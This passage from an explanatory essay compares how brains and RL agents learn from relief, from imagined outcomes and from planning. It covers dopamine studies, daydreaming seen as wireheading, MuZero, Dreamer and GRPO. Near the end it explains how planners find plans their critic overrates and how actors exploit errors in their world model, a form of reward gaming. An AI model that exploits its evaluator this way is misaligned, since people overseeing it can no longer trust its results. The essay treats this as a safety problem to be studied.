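Not all the evidence fits the idea of relief. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine tracks aversive stimulus duration and prediction but not value* (Goedhoop, van den Boom and colleagues, 2022) reports that dopamine in rats doesn't track how bad an unpleasant event is, or the prediction error it produces. The timing of dopamine release also depends on the location within the nucleus accumbens. *Aversive stimulus differentially triggers subsecond dopamine release in reward regions* (2012) reports that pinching a rat's tail releases dopamine in the core for as long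 as the pinch lasts, but in the surrounding shell only when it ends.

More recent mouse experiments also show differences between the two areas. In a study covered in Neuroscience News' *Your Brain Learns From Fear, Thanks to Dopamine*, mice had five seconds after a warning to move to the other side of a box. As they learned, dopamine changed substantially in the core and in part of the shell, but in different ways. Kutlu, Tat and colleagues found in *Dopamine release at the time of a predicted aversive outcome causally controls* that dopamine rises in the core when no shock arrives after a signal that none is coming. Researchers disagree about whether such a rise represents relief. Given these conflicts, relief is probably one of several things that dopamine reflects in this region, and the shell may be the better place to look for it.

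### The end of pain

The clearest evidence that animals can learn from relief comes from pain that has already begun. In *Pain relief produces negative reinforcement through activation of mesolimbic reward-valuation circuitry*, Navratilova, Xie and colleagues (2012) made a small cut in one hind paw of each rat. The next day they injected salt water near the nerve from the paw and put the rat in one chamber. Four hours later they numbed the nerve with an anaesthetic and put the rat in another chamber. After one session in each chamber, the rats preferred the one where the pain had stopped.

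The anaesthetic had no such effect when the rats had no cut, when they were tested four days after the injury, or when the experimenters numbed the other leg, so the rats must have liked the relief and not the drug. Dopamine in the shell of the nucleus accumbens peaked half an hour to an hour after the injection, when it had risen by 63%, with a large uncertainty of 24 percentage points either way. Cocaine raised it by about 500%. Injured rats started from the same level of dopamine as uninjured ones, so the rise wasn't just a return to normal.

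Blocking dopamine receptors in the shell before numbing the nerve eliminated the rats' preference for the chamber. This shows that they needed dopamine to learn from the relief, but we can't tell from the experiment whether blocking the receptors also made the relief less pleasant. Rats with almost no dopamine still seem to enjoy sugar, so these rats might have felt the same relief without learning from it.

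### Eating as relief

Hunger is also unpleasant, and eating ends it. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning*, which Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, developed, treats all such rewards as reductions in bodily need. The body has a set point, such as a healthy level of blood sugar or water, and D(H) measures how far its present state, H, is from that point. The reward at each step is the drop in distance:

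r = D(H_t) − D(H_{t+1})

Suppose a rat's set point for food is 10 units, a pellet adds 2 units, and D is the square of the distance from the set point.

| Food level | D before | D after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 6 to 8 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 8 to 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 to 12 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same pellet is worth 20 to a starving rat, 4 to one that is nearly full, and less than zero to one that has had enough. The formula also explains, without a separate rule for each case, how strong salt water can change from bad to good. Salt brings the body closer to its set point when the body lacks sodium and takes it further away at other times. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to dopamine responses to salt.

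Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent seeking these rewards is also keeping its body stable. Adding up the discounted rewards shows why:

total reward = D(H₀) − (1 − γ) × [D(H₁) + γD(H₂) + γ²D(H₃) + …]

The agent can't change its starting state, H₀, so it can increase its total reward only by making the later distances smaller. Closing a gap sooner is better than closing it later.

The formula also keeps an agent from gaining by hurting itself for the relief that follows, because it counts the injury as well as the relief. If pain moves D from 0 to 9 and back, the agent first gets −9 and then 9. With γ at 0.9, the total is −9 + 8.1 = −0.9, so the agent does better not to hurt itself.

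The theory makes eating a kind of relief, but it doesn't by itself explain why avoidance is rewarding. When a rat ends a painful shock, D falls and the rat gets a reward. If it avoids the shock, its body never leaves the set point, so r is 0. Avoidance can be rewarding only because the rat expected something worse, which requires a learned value for the warning. The theory also explains less about rewards such as play, where it is hard to say what the set point would be.

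*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* uses the same kind of reward to train artificial agents. Like any reward function, this one doesn't determine whether the agent chooses by predicting its future bodily state or by looking up a stored action value.

### Does the animal expect relief?

We can't tell from the persistence of Solomon's dogs whether they expected to be safe, because a dog with a stored inclination to jump would behave the same way as one that predicted a shock if it stayed. To separate these explanations, experimenters have to change the danger without letting the animal practise the response.

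People can pass this kind of test. De Wit's students mostly stopped responding to the warning for the disconnected wrist because of what the experimenters had told them. A stored action value couldn't have reflected that information.

In a comparable earlier study, Fernando and colleagues gave rats shocks under morphine or amphetamine, which should have made the shocks less unpleasant. There was no lever in the box at this stage. When the rats were later tested without drugs or shocks, they pressed the lever less than rats that had received the drug and the shocks separately. Making the shock less bad therefore changed their behaviour at once, whereas making the safety sound more pleasant had no effect until they heard it. Fernando and colleagues suggest that the rats pressed partly because they expected to prevent a shock, and partly out of a habit that the sound had strengthened.

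The effect of the milder shocks has another possible explanation. Fernando and colleagues think that fear of the box drives much of the pressing. Shocks under morphine may have made the box less frightening, and a calmer rat might press less without predicting what the lever does.

An experimenter could check this by training rats to press one lever to prevent shocks and another to prevent a loud noise. The rats would then experience the shocks under morphine, away from both levers, and later be tested without shocks, noises or drugs.

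| What controls pressing | Lever that prevented shocks | Lever that prevented noise |
|---|---|---|
| Stored inclination | No change | No change |
| Fear of the box | Fewer presses | Fewer presses |
| Predicted outcome | Fewer presses | No change |

As with food, an agent that stored a separate value for each kind of threat could produce the last pattern. The experimenter could rule this out by keeping the shocks just as painful but teaching the rats, away from the levers, that a new signal means no shocks will follow. If the signal then came on during the test, only rats that predicted what would happen without a press should leave the first lever alone and keep pressing the second.

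The same question applies to the rats that preferred the chamber where their pain had stopped. If they had stored a value for the chamber itself, they would still be drawn to it after the paw had healed. If they went there because they expected relief, they should lose interest once the pain was gone and regain it immediately after a new injury.

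## When does imagining an outcome lead to action?

If a critic scores predicted outcomes, imagining a good one might be rewarding. An animal that could reward itself this way would have little reason to look for food. Alignment researchers call it *wireheading* when an agent triggers its own reward system instead of doing what normally earns the reward. Herd raised this problem when he proposed that preferences are critic values, and said that a brain with this flaw would be bad at surviving.

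A planning program can avoid the problem by using the score of an imagined outcome only to compare actions, and never counting it as reward. But in Herd's strongest proposal, thinking of something valuable triggers dopamine, which also trains the actor. Suppose a slice of cake is worth 10 and the critic responds to the idea of cake as it does to real cake. (All the numbers about cake in this section are invented.) When a bored office worker's thoughts turn from a report worth 0 to cake, the prediction error, with γ at 1, is:

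δ = 0 + 10 − 0 = 10

This is as large as the error from an unexpected real slice, so it would strengthen the habit of daydreaming.

One commenter on Herd's post thought that any weakness of this kind would quickly get out of control, as with heroin. They saw no good solution except tying the critic firmly to basic needs. Innate social motives might also keep it in check, but they can fail too, as when cult members keep rewarding each other with approval.

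A reader of Byrnes's cake example made the objection more specific. Vividly imagining a mouthful of cake activates the idea of eating cake much more than looking for a cash machine does, even when the cash is for cake ingredients. Yet looking for the cash machine is more likely to lead to eating cake. Planning programs have a related weakness, in that they can choose plans that look good only because their world models are wrong. Daydreaming differs because the daydreamer may know that no cake is coming.

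### A sign that cancels the reward

Herd replied that the critic can learn to recognise fantasy. If a red light predicts food for a rat except when a blue light is also on, the rat's dopamine system learns not to predict food when both lights are on, as if the red light were worth 10 and the blue light −10. Some pattern of activity in the cortex might accompany thinking without acting, and it could cancel the value of a daydream in the same way.

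The critic could learn this because each time a daydream about cake ended without any cake, the error would be 0 + 0 − 10 = −10, which would lower the value of such thoughts.

Herd also thinks imagined rewards are weaker than real ones, which keeps imagination under the control of reality. His example is someone who spends the afternoon daydreaming about fresh meat and is very hungry by evening. The hunger is a bad outcome, so the critic should lower its estimate of whatever caused it. But the hunger comes hours after the daydream, and the person has thought about many other things in between. Brains can link a taste to sickness across such a gap, but Herd doesn't propose anything similar for daydreams.

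### From an idle thought to a forkful

Byrnes's reply rests on his idea that thoughts gain valence as they come closer to the real event, and doesn't depend on hunger. He also expects the cortex to contain signals that distinguish workable plans from fantasies, since people can usually tell the two apart. He suggests imagining that you ask someone out, first idly, then as a possible plan and then as a decision, and noticing your heart beat faster at each stage.

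The critic could learn this pattern from ordinary prediction errors. Suppose a child's thoughts about a treat worth 10 pass through four stages. Each stage starts with a value of 0, γ is 1 and the learning rate is 0.5.

| After | Idle thought | Possible way to get it | Decision | Forkful on its way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First treat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Second treat | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Third treat | 0 | 1.25 | 5 | 8.75 |
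| Fourth treat | 0.63 | 3.13 | 6.88 | 9.38 |

Value passes back one stage at a time, as it did from the rat's light to its tone. The second time, for example, moving from the decision to the forkful produces an error of 5 − 0 = 5, so the decision's value rises by 2.5.

Most idle thoughts lead nowhere, which keeps their value low. If every idle thought led to a treat, all four stages would eventually be worth 10. Suppose instead that an idle thought leads to a possible plan 20% of the time, a possible plan to a decision 50% of the time, and a decision to a forkful 80% of the time. The forkful is then worth 10, the decision 0.8 × 10 = 8, the possible plan 0.5 × 8 = 4 and the idle thought 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. An idle thought that turns into a plan produces an error of 4 − 0.8 = 3.2, and one that fades away produces an error of −0.8. Idle thoughts fade away four times as often as they turn into plans,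 so the errors balance and the value stays near 0.8.

Byrnes thinks the critic learns this pattern for thoughts in general, so once a new food seems good, every step toward it becomes appealing at once. A search for a cash machine is part of a plan the person has already decided on, so it would be worth about 8, while the vivid fantasy would be worth only 0.8. The fantasy keeps some value because it sometimes leads to a plan, which is how Byrnes explains why adults still daydream.

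Byrnes's earlier account ranked thoughts by how strongly they activated the idea of eating the cake, and loosely compared this strength to the probability of eating it. The cash machine is a clear counterexample. In January 2026, after the reader's criticism, Byrnes called that version dubious and rewrote it. He still suspects that strength of activation is part of what makes a thought seem real, but the new version does not depend on this. In the new version, the critic can use any signal that reliably comes before the real event. This answers the objection but makes the account harder to test, because almost any difference between plans and fantasies could serve as the signal.

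Byrnes also accepts that a fantasy can bring real reward, because a thought alone can trigger innate circuits. The critic's positive value for such a fantasy would be accurate, so learning wouldn't remove its appeal. With γ at 0.9, a daydream that gave a reward of 1 at every step forever would be worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, as much as the cake.

Another reader asked why people don't drift from planning for cake to imagining lying under a weighted blanket. Byrnes answered that the pleasure of the blanket comes mostly when a person first gets under it, after which their mind wanders, partly from boredom. If daydreams also give their reward only at the start, the idle thought about cake would be worth 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, still less than the 4 for a possible plan. But the daydream would then be worth less than the plan because the innate reward fades, not because of anything the critic has learned.

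### Telling imagination from perception

Both replies need a signal that marks a thought as imaginary. The brain wouldn't need this signal if it imagined things in a separate system, but Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) argue in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* that this would be very inefficient. To work out whether tea-flavoured jelly would taste good, a person has to use what they have learned about the taste of tea and the texture of jelly. A separate system would need a copy of that knowledge. If the brain uses the same system for imagining and perceiving, it needs some other way to avoid concluding, after the person imagines eating the jelly, that they have already had enough sweets for the day.

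People sometimes mistake what they imagine for what they see. In *Mistaking imagination for reality*, Dijkstra, Mazor and colleagues (2021) ran three experiments in which people imagined a striped pattern while looking for faint stripes on a screen. Imagining the pattern they were looking for made them more likely to report that it was there. In *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, Dijkstra and Fleming (2023) gave each participant only one trial, because people quickly learn that some of the patterns are real. They concluded that imagined and perceived signals mix, and that people judge a pattern to be real when the combined signal is strong enough.

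In *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, Dijkstra and colleagues (2025) then used a brain scanner to look for this signal. Participants imagined stripes sloping left or right while watching a screen of visual static, which contained faint diagonal stripes on half the trials. They then reported whether the screen had really shown any stripes (Scientific American, *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*). They were again more likely to report stripes that matched the ones they were imagining, even when the screen showed only static.

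Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area behind the temples, reflected the combined strength of imagined and real stripes and predicted the trials on which people would mistake one for the other. Dijkstra and her colleagues think a second region, the anterior insula, compares this activity with a threshold. For example, if the threshold were 5 and imagined and faint real stripes each contributed 3, neither would seem real alone, but the two together would. Unusually vivid imagery could pass the threshold by itself. The researchers haven't yet tested whether stimulating the fusiform gyrus makes things seem more real.

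These results support Herd's claim that imagined events usually produce weaker signals than real ones, and Byrnes cites the 2025 study in support of his own account. But planning to buy a cake next week and only dreaming of one both involve imagining a cake that isn't there. A critic that relied on signal strength would rate the vivid fantasy as more real than the search for a cash machine, which is the mistake Byrnes revised his account to avoid. The critic would need further information, such as whether the person has decided to act.

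Even to separate imagination from perception, the brain could use clues other than strength. One is control, since people usually control what they imagine. Some images come to mind unbidden, though, so Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea expect the brain to weigh several clues together. *A neuronal basis for mental imagery* (Fleming and Dijkstra, 2026) discusses recordings from single neurons in the human visual system. A computer could distinguish imagined objects from seen ones using only a small number of these neurons. The brain therefore has the information to separate the two, but nobody has shown that a critic uses it.

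### Waiting for a larger reward

Imagining the future can change what people choose. People usually give less weight to a reward the longer they have to wait for it. A common formula for this is:

value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

A larger k means less patience. Suppose someone can have €35 now or €60 in 50 days. With k at 0.02 per day, the later payment feels worth 60 / 2 = €30, so they take the €35. With k at 0.01, it feels worth 60 / 1.5 = €40, so they wait.

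Peters and Büchel (2010), in *Episodic future thinking reduces reward delay discounting…*, scanned people's brains while they chose between sooner and later rewards. People chose the later reward more often when the choices came with reminders of real events in their own future than in the standard task. Those who spontaneously pictured the events more vividly also changed their choices more. Later studies have also found that imagining personal future events makes people more patient.

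This is good evidence that imagination can affect a decision, but the participants weren't imagining the money. The reminders may have made the future in general feel closer, rather than raising the value of one predicted outcome. The participants also expected the events to happen, and choosing to wait took no more effort than choosing the money now.

### Fantasies that lower energy

Imagining an ideal future seems to discourage action when reaching that future takes work. In four experiments, Kappes and Oettingen (2011, *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*) had students imagine something going wonderfully well and then measured how energetic they were. One measure was systolic blood pressure, which tends to rise when people prepare for effort.

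In the first experiment, 164 women imagined wearing beautiful high-heeled shoes. Some then imagined how good they looked and how much everyone admired them, while others questioned whether the shoes were really that wonderful. Average blood pressure fell by 1.7 mmHg in the first group and rose by 0.2 mmHg in the second. This difference is small, and the women had no opportunity to buy the shoes during the experiment.

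In the second experiment, 50 students believed they were about to write an essay for a $200 prize. Those who imagined winning rated their energy at 2.18 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for those who imagined things going badly. This difference might have arisen because negative thoughts raised energy, not because positive thoughts lowered it, so the third experiment compared positive fantasies about the coming week with ordinary thoughts about it. Those who had positive fantasies again rated their energy lower, at 2.27 compared with 3.00.

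A week later, the 40 students who returned reported how well they had managed. On questions scored from 1 to 7, the fantasisers averaged 5.74 and the others 6.57. The second average is surprisingly high, because if the answers varied as widely as Kappes and Oettingen report, nearly everyone in that group would have needed an almost perfect score. The size of the difference is therefore hard to trust, and it also relies on the students' own reports.

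The fourth experiment is most directly relevant to the daydreaming objection. Eighty students who had gone at least four hours without food or drink ate dry, salty crackers. Half could then drink as much water as they wanted, and the rest stayed thirsty. Each student imagined either getting a top exam grade or drinking a glass of iced water.

| Group | Change in blood pressure after imagining the grade | Change after imagining the water |
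|---|---|---|
| Had drunk water | −7.1 mmHg | −1.6 mmHg |
| Still thirsty | 0.0 mmHg | −4.5 mmHg |

Blood pressure fell most when the fantasy matched what the student currently needed, although the difference among the thirsty students could easily be due to chance. Kappes and Oettingen think people partly enjoy the success in advance and then relax, as they would after real success. If so, imagining water makes people act a little as if they had already drunk some, an effect that imagining tea-flavoured jelly should not have.

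Neither Herd's reply nor Byrnes's predicts this. In the chain of four thoughts, an idle fantasy is worth less than a plan, but it doesn't make the plan less attractive. But a fall in blood pressure is only indirect evidence of lower motivation, and the experimenters didn't measure whether the thirsty students did less to get water. A better test would measure how hard thirsty people work for water after imagining either drinking it or a different, equally pleasant experience.

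Much of the related evidence comes from Oettingen's own group. Oettingen, Mayer and Portnow (2016) summarise earlier studies in which people with more positive fantasies put in less effort and were less successful in academic work, relationships and health. In one, students with more positive fantasies about someone they liked were less likely to start a relationship with that person over the next five months. Most of these studies only followed people over time, so other differences between the people could explain the results.

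### What turns an image into a plan

Oettingen and colleagues distinguish positive fantasies, which predict low effort and poor results, from positive expectations based on past performance, which don't. Someone who expects to pass an exam because they passed the last three has some reason to think that studying will help, whereas a fantasy about a top grade may leave out both the studying and the chance of failure.

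Sevincer and Oettingen (2014) argue that people can also use positive fantasies to regulate their own behaviour. In *mental contrasting*, a person imagines a wish coming true and then thinks about what stands in the way. People who do this tend to pursue the goal if they expect to succeed and not if they don't. In Byrnes's terms, thinking about the obstacle either turns an idle thought into a possible plan or shows the person that no plan is likely to work.

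Imagining an outcome may lead to action with less help when the action is easy. Kappes and Oettingen cite a 1982 study in which imagining a simple action, such as returning a prepaid postcard or accepting a free trial of cable television, made people more likely to do it. Choosing between money now and money later was just as easy.

An imagined outcome therefore seems most likely to lead to action when the person thinks they can reach it, knows what to do next, and doesn't already satisfy part of the need by imagining it. The first two conditions fit an agent that weights an outcome's value by its probability, as in Herd's formula. The third is the part of the daydreaming objection that still holds, because a critic that correctly distinguishes plans from fantasies can still treat a fantasy as rewarding in itself.

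The problem is worse for abstract values. People soon notice when they have only imagined eating a cake, but they get no such clear sign when they have only imagined defending freedom. They may enjoy the thought, and the approval of friends who share it, for years without making anyone freer. Herd imagines a man who argues about freedom with strangers on the internet for months, until he has no job and no money, and then starts to value the arguments less. With enough savings, he might have kept valuing them just as much.

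## What artificial agents show

It is hard to tell whether an outcome a person imagines directly determines an action or only trains habits that matter later. Programmers choose which of these happens in an artificial agent, and they can remove a part to see what changes. Some agents score imagined futures every time they act. Others use imagined futures only for training, and some agents learn without a critic.

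### Search before each move

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, searches through possible continuations before every move in chess, Go or shogi (Japanese chess). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules and trained it only on games against itself. Its neural network serves as an actor by giving each move in a position a probability, and as a critic by estimating the final result. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, but its network directed the search to the most promising moves.

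Unlike AlphaZero, its successor MuZero has to learn how each game works. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero's world model, which turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and predicts how each action will change that state. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the board games and set a new record across 57 Atari games.

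Each MuZero search consists of many short simulations, 800 per move in board games and 50 in Atari. At each step of a simulation, the program follows the action with the highest total of:

Q(s, a) + 1.25 × P(s, a) × √N(s) / [1 + N(s, a)]

Q(s, a) is the average value the search has found for the action so far, and P(s, a) is the probability the actor gives it. N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried the action, and N(s) counts all tries from that state. The second term steers the search towards actions that the actor favours and that the search has seldom tried. (The full formula has another small term that hardly matters in short searches.)

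Suppose a one-player game gives a reward only at the end, and values run from 0 to 1. The search has tried left three times, with an average value of 0.5, and right once, with a value of 0.6. The actor assigns a probability of 0.6 to left and 0.4 to right. The score for left is then 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.6 × 2/4 = 0.875, and the score for right is 0.6 + 1.25 × 0.4 × 2/2 = 1.1, so the next simulation goes right.

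The simulation continues until it reaches an action the search hasn't tried. The world model predicts the state that would follow, and the program adds this state to its tree of possible futures. The critic then scores the new state, say at 0.9, and the program uses this score instead of playing on to the end of the game. It passes the score back to every action that led to the state, so the average score for going right becomes (0.6 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.75.

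After the last simulation, the program compares how often it tried each action. Suppose it tried left 12 times and right 38 times. It will go right 76% of the time if it samples in proportion to those counts, or every time if it picks the action it tried most.

MuZero's search is close to Herd's account of deliberation, since an actor proposes actions, a world model predicts the resulting states and a learned critic scores those states. But the actor's probabilities also affect the choice, because the search spends more tries on actions with higher probabilities. MuZero's hidden state also differs somewhat from an outcome in Herd's sense. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it only to help predict rewards, values and good actions, so it need not represent anything as specific as sugar water. The model computes each hidden state from the previous state and the action, so the hidden state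 can also encode the action. The critic could then score the action and its result together, as in Byrnes's account.

### Practice in imagination

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls MuZero's method *decision-time planning*. The alternative is *background planning*, in which the agent uses its model to improve itself while it isn't interacting with the world. DeepMind's Dreamer programs are the best-known agents that work this way.

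*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version. Its world model learns from real experience and then generates imagined sequences of up to 16 steps, starting from states the agent has been in. The critic estimates the reward that would follow the last step. Suppose the critic values the starting state at 4, and an imagined sequence brings a reward of 3 and ends in a state worth 3. Ignoring discounting, the sequence is worth 6, which is 2 more than the critic's estimate, so the actor becomes more likely to take those actions. When the agent acts in its actual environment, the actor chooses actions without looking ahead or using the critic.

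With one set of settings, this agent did well on more than 150 tasks, and it was the first to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which learned a world model from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and practised only inside that model, never in the real game. When tested in the real game, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long episodes and found a diamond in 0.7%. The diamond rate is low, but finding one takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

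A Dreamer agent can also learn about the world before it has a task. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) let agents explore for rewards such as novelty, and used the task's rewards only to train a separate actor and critic. On 25 tasks involving simulated bodies, many ways of exploring produced agents that did as well as ones trained on the task throughout. In Crafter, a simplified, two-dimensional Minecraft, the best reached only 51% of that level. Like the rats that explored a maze before it contained food, the agents could use what they had learned once there was a reward.

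### Learning without a critic

*Reinforcement Learning* compares Dreamer 4's training to that of large language models, which also learn first from human data and then by reinforcement. Some language models go through the second stage without a critic. In *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1 in 2025, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and the program compares their rewards:

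advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four answers to a mathematics problem and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes every word of the right answer more likely and every word of the wrong ones less likely. If all four answers are right, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

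The group average serves as the baseline in policy gradient. It is a rough estimate of the expected reward for the prompt, so the method still estimates value. But the estimate comes from a handful of new answers, and the program discards it afterwards. The method also gives every word in an answer the same credit, whereas a critic's estimate could drop when an answer goes wrong halfway through.

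Companies with the strongest models publish too little about their training to show how often they train without a critic. GRPO, which has no critic, was at least common enough in 2026 for researchers to compare new methods against it. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares it with practice in imagination, using a small vision-language model. In the paper's system, DWELL, the same network serves as policy and world model, with a small set of extra weights for each role. The world model predicts the network's own internal state after an action, not the next image. The policy practises on these predictions and then acts without search.

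The table shows how often each method succeeded on three of the five kinds of task, and on average across all five. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a standard model-free method with an actor and a critic.

| Method | Pushing boxes | Crossing ice | Navigation | All five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO: critic, no imagination | 29% | 22% | 28% | 18% |
| GRPO: no critic, no imagination | 21% | 19% | 73% | 28% |
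| DWELL: critic and imagination | 53% | 51% | 39% | 38% |

DWELL did best on tasks where one wrong move, such as pushing a box into a corner, can ruin the rest of the task. GRPO did much better at navigation, where Li and colleagues think the current view often shows what to do next. The average they report for a manipulation task doesn't match its four component scores, but correcting it lowers DWELL's overall result only to about 36%.

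An agent trained without a critic can still take outcomes into account. Before acting, a language model can write out several plans, predict the result of each and reject the ones predicted to fail. Training would have strengthened this kind of reasoning if it led to rewards.

### The sugar-water test for machines

Suppose each kind of agent learned to press the left lever for sugar water, which then became worthless to it in another cage. We would expect them to behave differently at the levers:

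| Agent | What happens when it acts | First press after the change |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Search scores predicted states | Right, if it recognises the drink it predicts as the one that lost its worth |
| Dreamer | The actor chooses alone | Left, unless it has practised in imagination since the change |
| Policy trained without a critic | The policy chooses alone | Left, unless something in its input tells it about the change |

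MuZero could fail because it predicts reward directly from its hidden state. If its hidden states for drinking at the lever and drinking in the other cage have little in common, what it learned in the other cage won't carry over to the lever.

If Dreamer practised with the drink's new value, it could pass the test without evaluating any outcomes when it chose, much as Daw and colleagues suggested that people might. A language model could pass by reading that the drink is now worthless. De Wit's students similarly relied on what they had heard about the disconnected electrode.

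### Planning to learn and planning to act

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues at DeepMind studied where planning helps MuZero. They trained versions that used the full search for only some purposes, and tested them on eight tasks, including Go, two Atari games and the control of simulated bodies. A score of 0% matches an untrained agent, and 100% matches the full program.

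| What the agent uses full search for | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (looks one step ahead to learn) | 46.7% |
| Improving the actor | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions in the final test | 100% |

Search therefore helped mostly during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop in which search gives the actor better choices to imitate, and the improved actor then guides the next search. By the end, the actor has learned much of what search would find. Schrittwieser and colleagues had already found that MuZero played Atari games well when its actor chose moves without search. In the final test, search made a large difference only in Go and in a task where the agent swings up a jointed pendulum.

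Hamrick and colleagues also found that a shallow search was usually enough. Looking two steps ahead during training gave reasonable results even in Go. They suggested that many popular test tasks may not require much reasoning, which would make planning look less useful than it is.

Later work has not settled how much agents can gain from search at the moment of choice. The survey *World Models* (2026) argues that such search helps agents adapt to unfamiliar situations and recover from errors in their model or policy. But Hamrick and colleagues found that when their agents entered new mazes, search with a perfect simulator helped only modestly, and much less than training in those mazes would have.

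*Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) suggests that the difficulty often lies in judging the options. The researchers generated 16 possible action sequences for each of 64 situations from four tasks, then carried out every sequence to see which would succeed. Choosing at random succeeded 50.2% of the time, and choosing the sequence with the highest learned value succeeded 51.6% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing a successful sequence whenever there was one would have succeeded 59.4% of the time. However, the choice mattered in only 13 of the situations, so a larger experiment might give a different answer.

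### What a critic knows

A critic trained without a world model can still learn much about how the world works. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) tested this in Crafter. They trained an agent with PPO for 10 billion steps, then changed one feature of a game state at a time and recorded how the critic's estimate changed.

In Crafter, a player can collect a diamond only with an iron pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues found that, in 95.6% of 3,483 states, the critic gave its highest estimate to the version with both diamond and pickaxe. This suggests that the critic hadn't merely linked diamonds with reward, since adding a diamond would then have raised its estimate with or without the pickaxe. In 99.3% of cases, it also valued a ripe plant above an unripe one, which the agent can't eat.

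The critic's response to water also depended on the agent's condition. Naderi and colleagues measured the advantage of having water nearby as the difference between the critic's estimates with and without water in view. This advantage was positive in 82% of states and largest when the agent was both low on water and in poor health. The results for food were similar. This resembles Byrnes's account of how thirsty rats learn to value a drink. But the agent had often been short of water during training, while the rats that approached the salt lever had never been short of salt. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a critic of this kind could do what those rats did.

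Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic contains an implicit world model. The critic has learned some of the game's rules, but that doesn't make it a world model in the sense of a model that predicts what will happen. It produces only one number, so it can give a high value to a diamond and a pickaxe together without predicting that the agent will pick up the diamond. Most of the tests used states just before a success, and the results don't show whether the critic could work out the value of a diamond many steps away. All the results also come from a single training run.

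The agent also doesn't use its critic to choose actions, because in PPO the critic only helps to train the actor. In 69% of episodes, the agent ended the game by walking into lava, which didn't reduce its reward, whereas losing health through hunger or thirst did. In 72% of the states just before it entered the lava, the critic's estimate of future reward was negative. The actor may simply have learned to enter lava in those situations, so the negative estimates don't show that the agent chose to die because it predicted a bad future. When the researchers added a penalty of 2 for dying, the behaviour stopped, and the agent became better at finding diamonds.

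### When planners find the errors

A planner looks for the plan with the highest score, so it tends to find the plans that its critic or world model overrates. Suppose ordinary plans are worth 5 and the critic scores them 5, but one in a hundred is worth 0 and the critic scores it 9. The planner considers a random sample of plans and picks the one with the highest score.

| Plans considered | Chance of picking an overrated plan | Average score of chosen plan | Average real worth |
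|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.04 | 4.95 |
| 10 | 10% | 5.38 | 4.52 |
| 100 | 63% | 7.54 | 1.83 |
| 500 | 99% | 8.97 | 0.03 |

As the agent considers more plans, the predicted value of the one it chooses rises while its actual value falls. In real tasks, ordinary plans also differ in value, so some search helps before the errors outweigh the benefit. Hamrick and colleagues saw this in the new mazes, where performance improved slightly up to 125 simulations and then fell sharply.

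They also showed that a perfect world model doesn't solve the problem. When they replaced MuZero's selective search with one that tried every action in turn, performance collapsed, even when the search used the real game as its model. The errors must have come from the critic. It had learned mostly about situations that the actor's choices led to, so its scores for other situations were unreliable. The normal search avoids most of those situations because the actor guides it.

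Practice in imagination has the same weakness, because an actor can learn to exploit events that happen only in the model. Longer sequences make this worse. If each imagined step has a 2% chance of going wrong, a 16-step sequence is entirely correct 72% of the time, and a 100-step sequence only 13%. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports the same kind of drift in the world models of language-model agents.

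The usual remedies keep the agent close to situations its world model was trained on. Dreamer 4's training penalizes the agent for acting too differently from the people in its recordings. The planner in *MA-WAM* (2026) carries out only the first action of its chosen plan, then observes the result and plans again. Li and colleagues kept updating DWELL's world model with new experience. When the updates ended, the agent soon stopped improving, probably because it had started to reach situations that the model had never been trained on.

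Programmers can also train several models and distrust plans that the models score very differently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) covers these groups of models, called ensembles, and the principle of pessimism. Suppose three models score an unfamiliar plan at 14, 10 and −3, and a familiar one at 6, 6 and 5. The unfamiliar plan has the higher average, 7 compared with 5.7, but a pessimistic agent compares the lowest scores and picks the familiar plan. The same rule will make it miss some unfamiliar plans that really are better. Even with all these remedies, a planner may find plans that its own critic overrates, which becomes a safety problem in a more capable agent.

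### What performance can say about brains

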